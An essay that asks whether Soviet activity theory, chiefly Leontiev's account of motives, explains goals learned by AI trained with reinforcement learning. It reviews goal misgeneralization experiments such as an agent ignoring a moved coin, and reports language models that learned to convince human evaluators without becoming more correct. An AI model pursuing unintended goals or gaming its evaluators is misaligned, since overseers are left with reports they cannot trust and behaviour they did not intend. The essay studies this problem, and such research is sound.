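# Can Soviet activity theory's account of motive formation explain goals in trained AI?

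## The question and the background it needs

Activity theory is a school of psychology that Aleksei Nikolaevich Leontiev (1903–1979) and his colleagues developed in the Soviet Union from the 1930s onwards. Leontiev held that people form motives as they act, rather than starting life with a fixed set. A motive forms either when a person encounters an object that satisfies a need or when something the person did for another reason becomes worth doing for itself. Reinforcement learning is a method of training an AI system in which a scoring process rates what the system does and an algorithm then changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

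The puzzle that connects the two subjects is that a trained system may pursue neither the score it was trained on nor what the developers meant that score to measure, even though the developers chose the score and the algorithm has no other way to tell good behaviour from bad. Suppose a simulated robot earns a point each time it reaches a green door, and during training the green door is always at the end of a corridor. The robot may learn to head for green doors or for the ends of corridors, and it will earn the same points either way until someone moves the door.

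Leontiev asked a similar question about children. A child sits down to read because an adult requires it, and some months later reads without anyone asking. The adult's requirement explains why the child started reading but doesn't explain well why the child continues. *What constitutes "an activity"?*, an essay on activity theory, also uses learning to read as an example of a case where the link between what a learner does and what the whole activity is for becomes a problem. Does Leontiev's explanation of the child's reading also help with the robot?

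### Leontiev and the Kharkov group

Leontiev joined the Institute of Psychology in Moscow in January 1924. According to *The Life and Creative Path of A.N. Leontiev*, by his son A. A. Leontiev (2005), the institute's new management wanted a Marxist psychology and put the word "reactions" into the name of every laboratory. Leontiev worked there as assistant to Alexander Luria, who later became famous for his studies of brain injury, and both men soon began working with Lev Vygotsky, who arrived the same year. Vygotsky taught that people gain control of their own memory and attention through signs that their culture supplies. These signs are at first external, such as a knot in a handkerchief, and later become internal. Leontiev's first well-known book, on the development of memory, was part of this research programme.

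By the time the book came out, the group was in political trouble. The publisher's copies included a brochure in which Vygotsky and Leontiev confessed to idealist and mechanistic errors. Leontiev lost his post at the Academy of Communist Education in September 1931, according to the biography by his son, though Blunden (2009), in *Soviet Cultural Psychology*, puts the dismissal in 1930. At the end of 1931 Leontiev moved to Kharkov, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine, where a new psychoneurological institute had offered the group work. He led the psychologists there until 1935. Vygotsky visited but never moved there, and died in 1934.

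The Kharkov psychologists shifted the emphasis from signs to practical dealings with objects. Scholars dispute how far this broke with Vygotsky. Yasnitsky and Ferrari (2008), in *Rethinking the Early History of Post-Vygotskian Psychology*, report a common criticism that Vygotsky's students in Kharkov played down signs and conversation in favour of individual activity, but they stress the continuity. They also doubt that the Kharkov work was as much Leontiev's own creation as people often suppose, and prefer to see the group as a self-governing collective. Romashchuk (2013), in *A.N. Leontiev’s activity theory and the overcoming of double-factorial determination of psychic*, traces back to Vygotsky the underlying problem of how to avoid explaining the mind as the joint product of two factors, one social and one physiological. The Kharkov psychologists proposed that activity stands between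 the person and both factors.

Leontiev stated the problem himself much later, in *Activity and Consciousness* (Leontyev, 1972, the translator's spelling of his name). He attacked the "stimulus-response" pattern, in which things act on a passive subject and the psychologist records the result. The usual fix was to say that outside causes work through internal conditions. He thought this added nothing if "internal conditions" meant only internal states. Whether the ground takes a footprint also depends on its internal state, since soft ground does and hard ground does not, but the ground has no psychology. He thought the missing element was the subject's own practical contact with a world that resists and redirects what the subject does. So he replaced the two-part pattern with a three-part one of subject, activity and object.

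This makes Leontiev's work awkward to use in studying reinforcement learning, which descends from the tradition he was arguing against. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) traces the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning to trial-and-error learning, and that in turn to behaviourist psychology. A network's weights are internal states, and by the footprint argument it is not enough to observe that two networks respond differently to the same input. However, a reinforcement learning system's actions determine what it encounters next, and it learns from the results. This is at least closer to Leontiev's three-part pattern than the experiments he criticised.

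Leontiev's theory of motives was also criticized as poorly supported. Lidia Bozhovich, who had gone to Kharkov with him, became its sharpest critic from within. In remarks that Yasnitsky and Ferrari quote, she complained that he treated the development of needs abstractly and fell back on historical materialism wherever he lacked concrete findings, in a field where experimental data were "very scarce". Even if his concepts fit a trained network well, that would not make the theory better supported as an account of human motives.

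### What reinforcement learning does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and a process outside it assigns the behaviour a number, called the reward. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes.

A basic policy-gradient update, the ancestor of many methods in use today, changes them as follows:

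change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the logarithm of the action's probability changes as that weight increases, so a small step along the gradient makes the action more likely. The learning rate is a constant that sets the size of the step. The advantage is the reward minus the reward expected in that situation. It is positive when the action turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse.

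The smallest case has one situation, two actions (left and right) and two weights, which serve directly as the actions' scores. The policy converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. Suppose the system goes left and the advantage is 1. For this kind of policy, the gradient for the chosen action's score is one minus that action's probability, here 0.5. The gradient for the other score is minus the other action's probability, here −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the score for left rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the score for right falls by 0.25. The probability of going left is now *e*^0.25 / (*e*^0.25 + *e*^−0.25), or about 0.62.

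A second success with the same advantage would raise the probability of left to about 0.71. If the advantage on the first step had been −1, the probability would have dropped to 0.38. An advantage of 0 would have changed nothing, because a reward that is exactly as large as expected has no effect on the weights, however large it is.

Most tasks take many steps, which raises the problem of credit assignment, or deciding which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen. In a game of forty moves with a single reward at the end, the crudest rule multiplies the gradients of all forty moves by the same number, so a pointless move in a won game gains as much as the move that won it. Over thousands of games most of this cancels out, because the pointless move also appears in losses. But a move that regularly accompanies winning keeps its gain, whether or not it contributed anything.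 Similarly, inside the network, the update makes the largest changes to the weights that most affected the probability of the action, whatever those weights were computing. In the corridor example, computations that detect green doors and computations that detect the ends of corridors could both gain from the same point.

Reward enters the formula only as part of the advantage, which scales the change to the network. The sign of the advantage determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. Nothing in the formula encodes the reward as something for the network to seek, let alone the developers' reason for giving it. If two developers reward the same actions by the same amounts for different reasons, two identical networks will change in the same way.

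A trained system can pursue reward. If a network can pick up signs of how the scoring works, it may well develop computations that aim at the score, and training will strengthen those computations whenever they succeed. But this is only one possible result of training, and it needs explaining as much as the others do. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the "reward hypothesis", the standard assumption that every goal can be expressed as the maximisation of an expected sum of rewards. This assumption concerns how a designer can express a goal, and it leaves open whether a system trained on those rewards acquires the same goal.

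### How developers train a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of language models. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the usual order. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model produces text like that in its sources, which nobody has required to conform to any particular set of values. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller collection of examples to make the model follow instructions and to replace some of its default responses with preferable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge responses, and developers use the judgements to train a classifier, whose output serves as the reward.

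*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article about liability for AI agents, adds a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers use it to improve reasoning and the ability to keep at a task for a long time, and do not intend it to shape the model's values. But according to the article, models with a great deal of such training "seem to internalize goal-pursuit itself". This claim is cautiously worded and needs experimental support. If it is right, the result resembles the case of the child who began reading on request, because the trainers set the tasks for one purpose and the training produced a disposition which that purpose does not explain.

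The order of the training stages matters for any comparison with Leontiev. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) objects that current models acquire most of their skills in pretraining and have values added afterwards as a superficial fix, and it proposes integrating values from the first token instead. Whether or not that proposal is right, the current order means that a language model has been trained on descriptions of nearly every human motive before it receives its first reward. Reinforcement might therefore select and strengthen a pattern the model already has. A game-playing network that learns from reward alone starts with no information about human motives, so reinforcement would have to build the pattern from scratch. Results from one kind of system should not be applied to the other without argument.

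### Learned goals, and Leontiev's "goal"

In this report, a learned goal is an outcome that a trained AI system steers towards across changed conditions. A system steers towards an outcome if it finds another route when someone blocks the first. It must do so in surroundings that differ from those of its training, because otherwise a goal would look the same as a memorised sequence of movements. The system need not be aware of the goal or able to put it into words. Learned goals also come in degrees, since a system may keep steering towards an outcome under some changes and stop under others.

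Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The robot that runs past the green door to the end of the corridor would be an example. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) lists goal misgeneralization among the problems that have grown worse as AI has scaled up.

The definition of learned goals also leaves out some of what one might call an AI's goals. It covers only the part that comes from training and carries over from one request to another. *How to Count AIs* describes an AI's goals as generalisations from six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards used in alignment training, the examples and rewards used in training with verifiable rewards, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the environment. If a user asks for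 a plan for a poetry reading, the model will work towards one, but that aim comes from the request and the next request will replace it.

In English translations of Leontiev, the object for whose sake a person carries on an activity is its "motive", and a "goal" is the conscious, immediate target of a single action. A hunter's motive may be food, while his goal for the afternoon is to make a trap. A learned goal in an AI system is therefore closer to Leontiev's "motive" than to his "goal", so this report uses "aim" for his "goal". Writers on computing have not always kept motives and aims apart. *A Knowledge Representation Perspective on Activity Theory* (2018), which translates the theory into formal logic, describes the object as the goal of the activity and the motive as its ultimate goal, so it uses "goal" for most of what Leontiev was trying to distinguish.

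The question of whether Leontiev's account can explain learned goals has three parts, and the answers may well differ. The first and easiest is whether his concepts describe anything real in a trained network. Success here would not count for much, because almost any psychological vocabulary can be applied to almost any system if it is interpreted loosely enough. The second is whether the theory predicts which goals a given course of training will produce. This is harder to show, and there is reason for doubt in advance, since the same work on formal logic calls activity theory "not a predictive theory" and recommends it as a lens for looking at problems. The third is whether the theory adds anything to rival accounts, since even correct predictions would be of little use if those accounts already made them. The rival that matters most here is shard theory, which explains a system's values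 as influences on its decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated in certain contexts.

### Earlier work on the comparison

About ten searches, one of them in Russian, turned up no published study that uses Leontiev's terms to explain the goals of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Several lines of work come close to doing so.

The closest earlier work is Russian. Osipov, Panov and Chudova (2014) observed that AI research usually takes an agent's goals as given and leaves out how they arise, and they drew on Vygotsky and Leontiev to fill this gap. They built an agent's picture of the world from "signs", each with a name, an image, a shared cultural significance and a personal meaning that depends on what the agent has done with the object before. Panov (2019), in *Goal Setting and Behavior Planning for Cognitive Agents*, used this scheme in a planning algorithm that works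 backwards from a desired situation to the present one. He lists several ways of setting goals that activity theorists recognise. In one, a side result of an action becomes a goal once the person becomes aware of it and connects it with a motive, which is very close to the process at issue here. However, his algorithm models a different mechanism, in which the agent identifies intermediate goals while planning and adopts a given goal by linking it to a motive. More importantly, a designer wrote the rules for this. Panov's work shows that goal-setting along the lines of activity theory can be programmed, but not whether anything like it arises by itself when a network learns from reward.

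The programme is still active. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) presents Leontiev's theory as part of the basis of its research on planning and goal-setting, and a contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the sign-based model to embodied agents. Osipov and Panov's *Rational behaviour planning* lists reinforcement learning as a keyword, but it is about how an agent in a game generates a plan of action from a behaviour script.

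El Maouch and Jin (2022) use activity theory to criticise AI research. They argue that the field has inherited a methodological crisis from psychology, which they trace to the split between mind and body. In another paper they model how a sense of agency emerges, and mention a possible use in AI. Neither paper is about how reward changes a network.

Some AI research touches on the same problem without drawing on Leontiev. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study reward functions that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. This resembles the shift Leontiev describes, but the confusion is in the reward that people specify before any learning takes place, whereas his shift happens in the learner. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reports of their motivation with their performance,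 effort and choices between two tasks. These comparisons are evidence about whether a model has something like motivation at a given moment, but much weaker evidence about how it acquired that motivation.

The links drawn here between Leontiev's concepts and trained networks are therefore largely this report's own inferences. Where a link comes from Leontiev or an AI researcher, the text names the source.

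## Motive, aim and operation, and Leontiev's test for telling them apart

Whether Leontiev's concepts describe anything real in a trained network depends on what he meant by a motive. He defined motives by contrast with the aims of actions and the operations that carry out those actions.

### Activity, action, operation

In *A Contribution to the Theory of the Development of the Child's Psyche*, Leontyev (1945) used "activity" only for a process that answers a particular need and whose object, what it is directed at, is also what moves the person to do it. Remembering is not normally an activity in this sense, because people seldom remember things to satisfy a need to remember. An action is a process directed at something that does not itself move the person. Its motive lies in the larger activity it belongs to, and the person performs it only because they see how its immediate target relates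 to that motive. A target understood in this way is the action's aim.

Leontiev's standard example is a beater in a prehistoric hunt, in a passage that Cole (2005) quoted to fellow activity theorists in a mailing-list message, *Re: Request for Leont'ev's hunting excerpt*. The beater needs food, or perhaps clothing from the animal's skin. He frightens a herd towards hunters waiting in ambush, and his part ends there. A man hunting alone who did this would go hungry. It makes sense only because other people will kill the game and give the beater a share. So the hunt is his activity and frightening the game is his action. Leontiev concluded that the link between aim and motive reflects "objective social connections and relations rather than natural ones".

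*The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, a later chapter by Leontiev, gives another example. Someone who is moved by food prepares fishing gear, either to use it or to hand it over for part of the catch. Food is still the motive that arouses the person, but the aim of preparing the gear now directs what the person does. Leontiev adds that one action can serve different activities. If we know only that a man set out for a certain place and got there, we know his aim but not his motive.

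Operations are the ways in which a person carries out an action under given conditions. Someone who wants to memorise a poem may write it out at home and repeat it silently elsewhere, using different operations for the same aim because the conditions differ. In Leontiev's best-known example, a learner driver has to make changing gear an aim in itself. Later it becomes part of changing speed, and the driver thinks about the hill or the next turning and no longer notices changing gear. Similarly, a novice on a rifle range first practises squeezing the trigger smoothly, then aims to hit the target and stops attending to the trigger. The marksman still perceives its pressure and can attend to it again at any moment. *Units and Motives in Activity Theory* adds that an operation becomes a conscious action again when something goes wrong.

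In reinforcement learning, "action" means a single move, such as one step to the right. In Leontiev's terms, such a move is closest to an operation, since it depends on the conditions in front of the agent and serves something beyond itself. But Leontiev held that conscious operations have to begin as actions and become automatic afterwards, whereas a policy-gradient update can make a well-timed jump more likely without the jump ever having been an aim. It is also doubtful that networks, at least game-playing ones, perform actions in Leontiev's sense, because an action requires an aim that the agent relates to a motive, and skilled play does not show that the network has such an aim. A language model that writes down what it needs to find out before it edits a program is a better candidate, if the written plan governs what it does next.

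Leontiev would have put the machine lower still. He thought that when a person solves a problem with a calculator, the machine's operations are part of that person's action, and that only a "crazy" machine that had escaped human control could perform operations that served nobody's aim. By this standard, an AI system has operations, while the people who build and use it have the aims and motives. This describes a calculator well, but it is a poor description of a system that steers towards an outcome nobody involved has as an aim, and researchers have now produced such systems on purpose.

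### The student and the history book

Since one action can serve several motives, we cannot identify the motive just by watching the action. Leontiev's 1945 essay addresses this problem with a thought experiment. A student preparing for an examination is reading a history book when a friend says that the book is not needed for the examination. If the student readily puts the book down, the motive was to pass, and the reading was only an action within the activity of preparing for the examination. If the student keeps reading, or gives up the book with regret, the book's content was itself the motive, and the reading was an activity in its own right.

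Regret counts as evidence because Leontiev tied feelings to whole activities, not to the separate processes within them. A person may enjoy walking through cold rain and be miserable walking in fine weather, depending on what the walk is for. If a student stops reading but regrets it, the reading offered the student something other than help with the examination.

In its general form, the test involves breaking the connection between a behaviour's immediate target and its suspected motive, and making sure the subject knows the connection is broken. If the behaviour then stops, the suspected motive was driving it, but if it continues, something about the target was driving it.

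Leontiev's student is imaginary, but psychologists have run similar experiments on animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a study in which rats pressed a lever for one sort of food and received another sort without pressing. The experimenters then made one of the foods repellent by following it with an injection that causes nausea. They put the rats back at the lever, which now delivered nothing. Rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. They could not have learned this during the test, because no food arrived, so their pressing must have depended on how much they now valued the food. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the food had become repellent.

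The student's friend removes the book's connection with the examination but leaves passing as desirable as before. Adams and Dickinson instead kept the connection between lever and food but made the food unappealing, as if the student had lost all interest in passing. Experimenters can also do what the friend did, by giving the rat its food whether or not it presses the lever.

The overtrained rats show a gap in Leontiev's reasoning, because they kept pressing levers even though it would be odd to say that lever pressing had become their motive. The usual explanation is habit, in which the situation triggers the response regardless of the outcome's current value. Similarly, a student who keeps reading might be engrossed, or might just be partway through a chapter and used to finishing chapters. Telling these apart would take a further test, such as taking the book away and seeing whether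 the student looks for another copy. The definition of a learned goal already requires this kind of persistence.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the best-known experiments of this kind on trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

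In Leontiev's terms, the researchers separated a target (the end of the level) from a suspected motive (the coin), and the agent still headed for the target. But the student understood the friend's remark, whereas the agent was told nothing and had only the picture on the screen. Langosco and colleagues allow that such an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. If so, it did not reject the coin in the way that a student rejects a book.

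The coin still had some effect. The researchers worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, and their agents hit it somewhat more often. Some pull towards coins seems to have survived, much as the student who stops reading with regret still feels some pull to read on. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, suggests a more mundane reason for a small surplus of coins in its own standard agent: an agent that has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck lives long enough to bump into more coins. Comparing agents with a coin-blind policy guards against this, provided that the policy survives equally well.

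The first result also didn't establish what the agent was heading for. The tall wall is at the right-hand end of a level, so "move right" and "move to the wall" fit the result equally well. More experiments favoured "move right". They also showed that the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses the moves, even though both were trained in the same process with the same reward.

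When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later went to coins anywhere in the level. What the agent came to pursue therefore depended heavily on whether training had ever separated the coin from the end of the level.

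A maze experiment gave a similar result. A simulated mouse, trained on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Here, a little variation in the cheese's position during training did not correct the problem. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In 2023 Alex Turner's group studied a network of this type that had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares in that corner. The group found that the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was to the point where the two routes parted. The group also identified eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. If a network can switch between two targets depending on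 the layout, a single run of the examination test may give the right answer for one maze and the wrong one for the next.

In another variant, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that remained after excluding those where the red line blocked the way, so it followed colour rather than shape. Neither choice was a mistake by the standard of its training, where the colour yellow and the line shape had always appeared together.

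The experiment closest to Leontiev's fishing gear uses keys and chests. The agent collects keys in a maze, each chest it opens uses up one key, and only opening a chest brings reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half the test keys were useless. The agent still routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although this gained it nothing and delayed the reward. It may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may merely have learned the rule "take every key", which never hurt in training because keys were scarce. The agent would act the same way in either case, which was also the difficulty with the overtrained rats.

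### Newer tests, and language models

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study of the same type. They trained agents to find an object with a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage with a newly assigned goal object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

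Training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects, so the agents might well have behaved erratically. In fact their choices were close to consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, on the assumption that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used those scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

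The agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first-stage object after a second stage that did not reward those features. One would expect this of a motive that can outlive the circumstances that formed it, but the old object did not appear in the second stage, so the agents had little occasion to unlearn the preference. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive and limited how much the agents came to prefer the new features of the second object. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably.

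In Brown and Young's mazes shape usually counted for more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier gem experiment had followed colour. The objects and set-ups differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither is enough to infer a general rule. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that an agent may reach gems more often than lines either because it prefers gems or because it is better at getting to them. Even an agent that moves at random usually reaches some object before time runs out. The study therefore plots preferences together with capabilities, and it used very small mazes without dead ends so that differences in difficulty would not be mistaken for differences in preference.

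The evidence for language-model agents is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the moved coin. For systems that answer questions, its example of misalignment is an experiment in which training on feedback made them better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The report classes this as goal misspecification, because the fault lay in what the feedback rewarded. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that feedback may also lead agents astray by rewarding the appearance of correctness, and that in a long task even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later steps before anyone notices. A common remedy is to use models that score each step of an agent's reasoning. According to the survey, these help with steps that someone can check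 immediately, mostly in mathematics, but have not been shown to detect an agent that is pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

None of this amounts to Leontiev's test. Applying it would require a case where convincing the evaluator no longer matters and the model knows it, for instance because a program will check the answer and no person will read the explanation. The model should then put less work into the explanation if it had learned to pursue only approval, but keep polishing it if it had come to pursue convincing explanations for their own sake.

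Language models have the advantage that an experimenter can simply tell them, as the friend told the student. But pretraining includes many stories of people who drop a task when they learn it is pointless, and a model may reproduce that pattern regardless of how later training affected its goals. The request itself also gives the model an aim, so the experimenter has to use the same request throughout the comparison. Otherwise, a change in behaviour may show only that the model follows instructions.

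### Does the motive explain the behaviour?

A more basic objection concerns the definition of motive itself. In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology* Leontiev calls the object of an activity its "true motive" and says that an activity which seems to have no motive has a hidden one. Under these two statements, no activity could count as lacking a motive. The explanation also becomes circular, because we say the student reads because the history is the motive, and our evidence that the history is the motive is that the student reads.

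Blunden (2009) makes a related complaint in *An Interdisciplinary Concept of Activity*. He argues that activity theorists take their list of activities from other sciences and make them fit by "arbitrarily defining suitable 'objects'". His example is a spinner in a mill, who takes part in an activity whose object, according to the theory, is yarn. But the spinner is there for wages and the employer for profit, so yarn doesn't explain why either of them is there. In *What constitutes "an activity"?* he concludes that a "motive" of this sort is a social category, roughly the same as demand, and cannot explain why people act as they do.

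An account of motive can therefore go wrong in two ways. The theorist may infer the motive from the behaviour, or may ascribe to a person a motive that belongs to the community. *Units and Motives in Activity Theory* finds the second fault even in the example of the hunt, where the theory ascribes the motive to the whole group. The paper also denies that an "objective motive" exists. Its criticism of the hunt is slightly unfair, because in Leontiev's own passage the beater's need for food or clothing moves him, and the group explains how frightening game can serve that need. The criticism is much stronger in the case of the spinner.

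Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is whatever the agent appears to optimise in the new environment. Without this distinction, it is easy to repeat the spinner mistake with a trained system and say that the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin because the developers trained it to collect coins.

One way to repair Leontiev's definition is to separate object from motive. In *Vygotsky and Activity Theory*, Blunden suggests that the motive is what makes the object desirable, either in itself or as a step towards something else. Lloyd (2014), in a mailing-list discussion, prefers to keep Leontiev's phrase and to read "true motive" as the origin of the motive that now compels the person. Lloyd's reading removes the circularity, but it also turns the definition into a claim about the past, which the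 examination test can't check. The test can show that the student now reads for the sake of the history, but not how that came about. In the CoinRun agent, the current motive clearly differs from its origin, since training rewarded coins and the agent now heads for the end of the level.

The test itself does more to rescue the concept than either repair, because a motive that someone infers in one situation has to predict behaviour in another, and the prediction can fail. Langosco and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. The probability of a candidate objective, once we have seen the agent's path, is proportional to

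prior probability of the objective × probability of that path for an agent with that objective

Suppose the agent's objective is either the coin or the end of the level, each with a prior probability of 0.5. In training levels the coin is at the end, so either objective would produce the observed path with the same probability, say 0.9. Each objective therefore stays at 0.5, even after a thousand such levels. Now someone moves the coin to the middle, and the agent runs past it. If that path has a probability of 0.05 for an agent that seeks the coin and 0.9 for one that seeks the end, the probability that the agent seeks the end rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

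Their definition also addresses habits. They compare two explanations of the path: it comes either from an agent with some objective or from a "device", a fixed policy that optimises nothing. They score each explanation by averaging the probabilities that its possible agents or devices assign to the path, weighted by their priors. A case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and the explanation by objectives gives the path the higher probability. They checked the definition with explicit calculations in a simple grid world. Brown and Young's predictions avoid circularity more simply, because their scores had to fit choices that were not used to produce them. The scores would have failed this test if the agents' choices had been inconsistent.

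However, the calculation can divide probability only among the motives that someone has listed. A student who reads on may be enjoying the history, putting off a duller book, or trying to show the friend that serious people don't care about examinations. Reading on implies that the examination was not the only motive. It doesn't establish that the content of the book was the motive, although Leontiev thought this was "obvious".

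The choice of situation matters just as much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides the levels of the keys-and-chests game by whether they reveal the difference between an agent that wants only chests and one that also wants keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, most levels don't, because the second agent collects its keys a little too early but still goes on to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, most levels do, because it makes long detours for keys before opening chests. A tester who tried only levels of the first kind would find almost nothing wrong with the second agent, even after many levels. The tester knows to try the second kind only because he already suspects that the agent may want keys for their own sake. If nobody has thought of a motive, nobody knows which situation would reveal it, and testers can only hope to find some trace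 of it inside the network.

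## How a need finds its object, and what reward corresponds to

A theory of how motives form would tell testers which motives to look for. In *Activity and Personality*, a chapter of his 1975 book, Leontiev wrote that until a need is first satisfied, it "does not know" its object, the thing that would satisfy it. The person has to discover the object by acting. From then on the object, as the person perceives or imagines it, arouses and directs activity, and so becomes a motive. *The Concept of Motive in A. N. Leontiev and the Problem of the Quality of Motivation* (2016), a Russian article by his grandson D. A. Leontiev, describes a change from undirected searching to purposeful activity. Psychologists in this tradition call this change the objectification of the need.

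Imprinting in birds is a simple example of a need finding its object. A newly hatched gosling is ready to follow something, but not yet its mother in particular. She is usually the first large moving thing it sees, and it follows her from then on. Konrad Lorenz arranged for some goslings to see him first, and they followed him instead.

Leontiev thought that objects also change the needs they satisfy. If one kind of food replaces another in an animal's surroundings, the animal still needs food, but the need has a different content. He held that this goes much further in people, because they produce the objects of their needs. He quoted Marx's remark that hunger for cooked meat eaten with a knife and fork is a different hunger from that for raw meat torn with hands and teeth. One could object that a starving person will eat either. Leontiev replied that starvation can reduce people to the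 condition of animals, and that this reveals nothing about their human needs. His reply is too convenient, since it excludes the cases in which the two hungers look alike.

He also thought that in people, activity creates needs, which lead to further activity. They at first act to meet vital needs, but later meet those needs so that they can act, as a composer may eat mainly to keep composing. He rejected the idea that development simply runs from need to activity and back to need, as when an animal gets hungry, eats and gets hungry again.

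Gabay (2011), in the Russian article *The Development of Substantive Conceptions of Activity and the Activity Approach in Psychology*, objects that Leontiev stops just before the act that satisfies the need. Leontiev's example of an ape using a stick ends when the ape gets the banana and leaves out the eating. Gabay attributes this omission partly to Soviet ideology, which honoured production and overlooked personal consumption, and argues that the missing act is the key to the problem of reinforcement. This is a serious gap because Leontiev holds that a motive forms when the need is first satisfied, but says little about how satisfaction changes the animal to form it. Reinforcement learning specifies exactly how a reward changes a network, but it is much less clear what need, if any, the reward satisfies.

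### Leontiev against hedonism

Leontiev thought that people pursue objects, even if satisfaction creates their motives. He rejected hedonism, his name for the view that people are really after satisfaction. He saw emotions as internal signals of how the pursuit is going. An emotion reflects the relation between a motive and the success, or likely success, of acting on it, and it arises before the person has made any reasoned assessment.

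Leontiev supported this with cases in which the same event produces opposite feelings. Meeting a bear usually frightens people but may delight a hunter. Some people say sneezing is pleasant, yet a Chekhov character who sneezes in a theatre is horrified. The feeling depends on the motive, so Leontiev concluded that it cannot be the motive's source. This does not quite follow, because a hedonist can answer that the hunter took up hunting for pleasure and that the joy at seeing the bear is part of that pleasure.

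The hardest case for Leontiev is an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate certain brain areas. Leontiev accepted that such rats continue endlessly and that people do similar things with narcotics. But he denied that this tells us anything about the real nature of motives, because such behaviour ruins life instead of affirming it. The harm is a reason to avoid the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is irrelevant to motivation.

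He could have given the better reply that the electrode gave the rats a route to the brain signal that bypassed food, water and everything else they would normally have had to find. Without such a route, an animal can produce the signal only by dealing with objects, so its behaviour forms around those objects. It is also doubtful that the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Kent Berridge and colleagues have since argued that such stimulation can make an animal want something without getting much pleasure from it.

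### What could be the need in training?

To count as a need, something in training would have to exist before it had any particular object, and it would have to make the learner search for one. An object would have to be able to satisfy it. It would also have to be a state of the learner, since Leontiev's needs are states of whoever is acting.

The reward signal is a poor match for Leontiev's concept of need. A need is indefinite until it meets its object, whereas a reward function is definite from the start. For example, the program that scored the CoinRun agent already specified the coin. Reward also arrives after the act, which makes it more like the satisfaction of a need than the need itself.

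Even if reward corresponds to the satisfaction of a need, Leontiev's account has a gap. Only the coin brought reward, so the coin should have become the motive, but the agent ran to the end of the level instead. Animals can also fix on the wrong object, as Lorenz's goslings did, but Leontiev gives no rule for when this will happen. Credit assignment offers at least the beginning of one, because an update can strengthen the pursuit of anything that regularly accompanied the reward.

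Another possible counterpart to a need is the "pressure" that training exerts through weight updates. Updates precede any learned goal, and an untrained agent's behaviour resembles undirected searching. However, the searching comes from randomness in the policy, not from any lack. An update also happens after the agent has acted, so it is not a state the agent is in while choosing. Finally, an animal stops eating once it has had enough, but the agent goes on collecting coins after the pressure ends. The updates stop when it collects every coin as expected, because the advantage is then zero.

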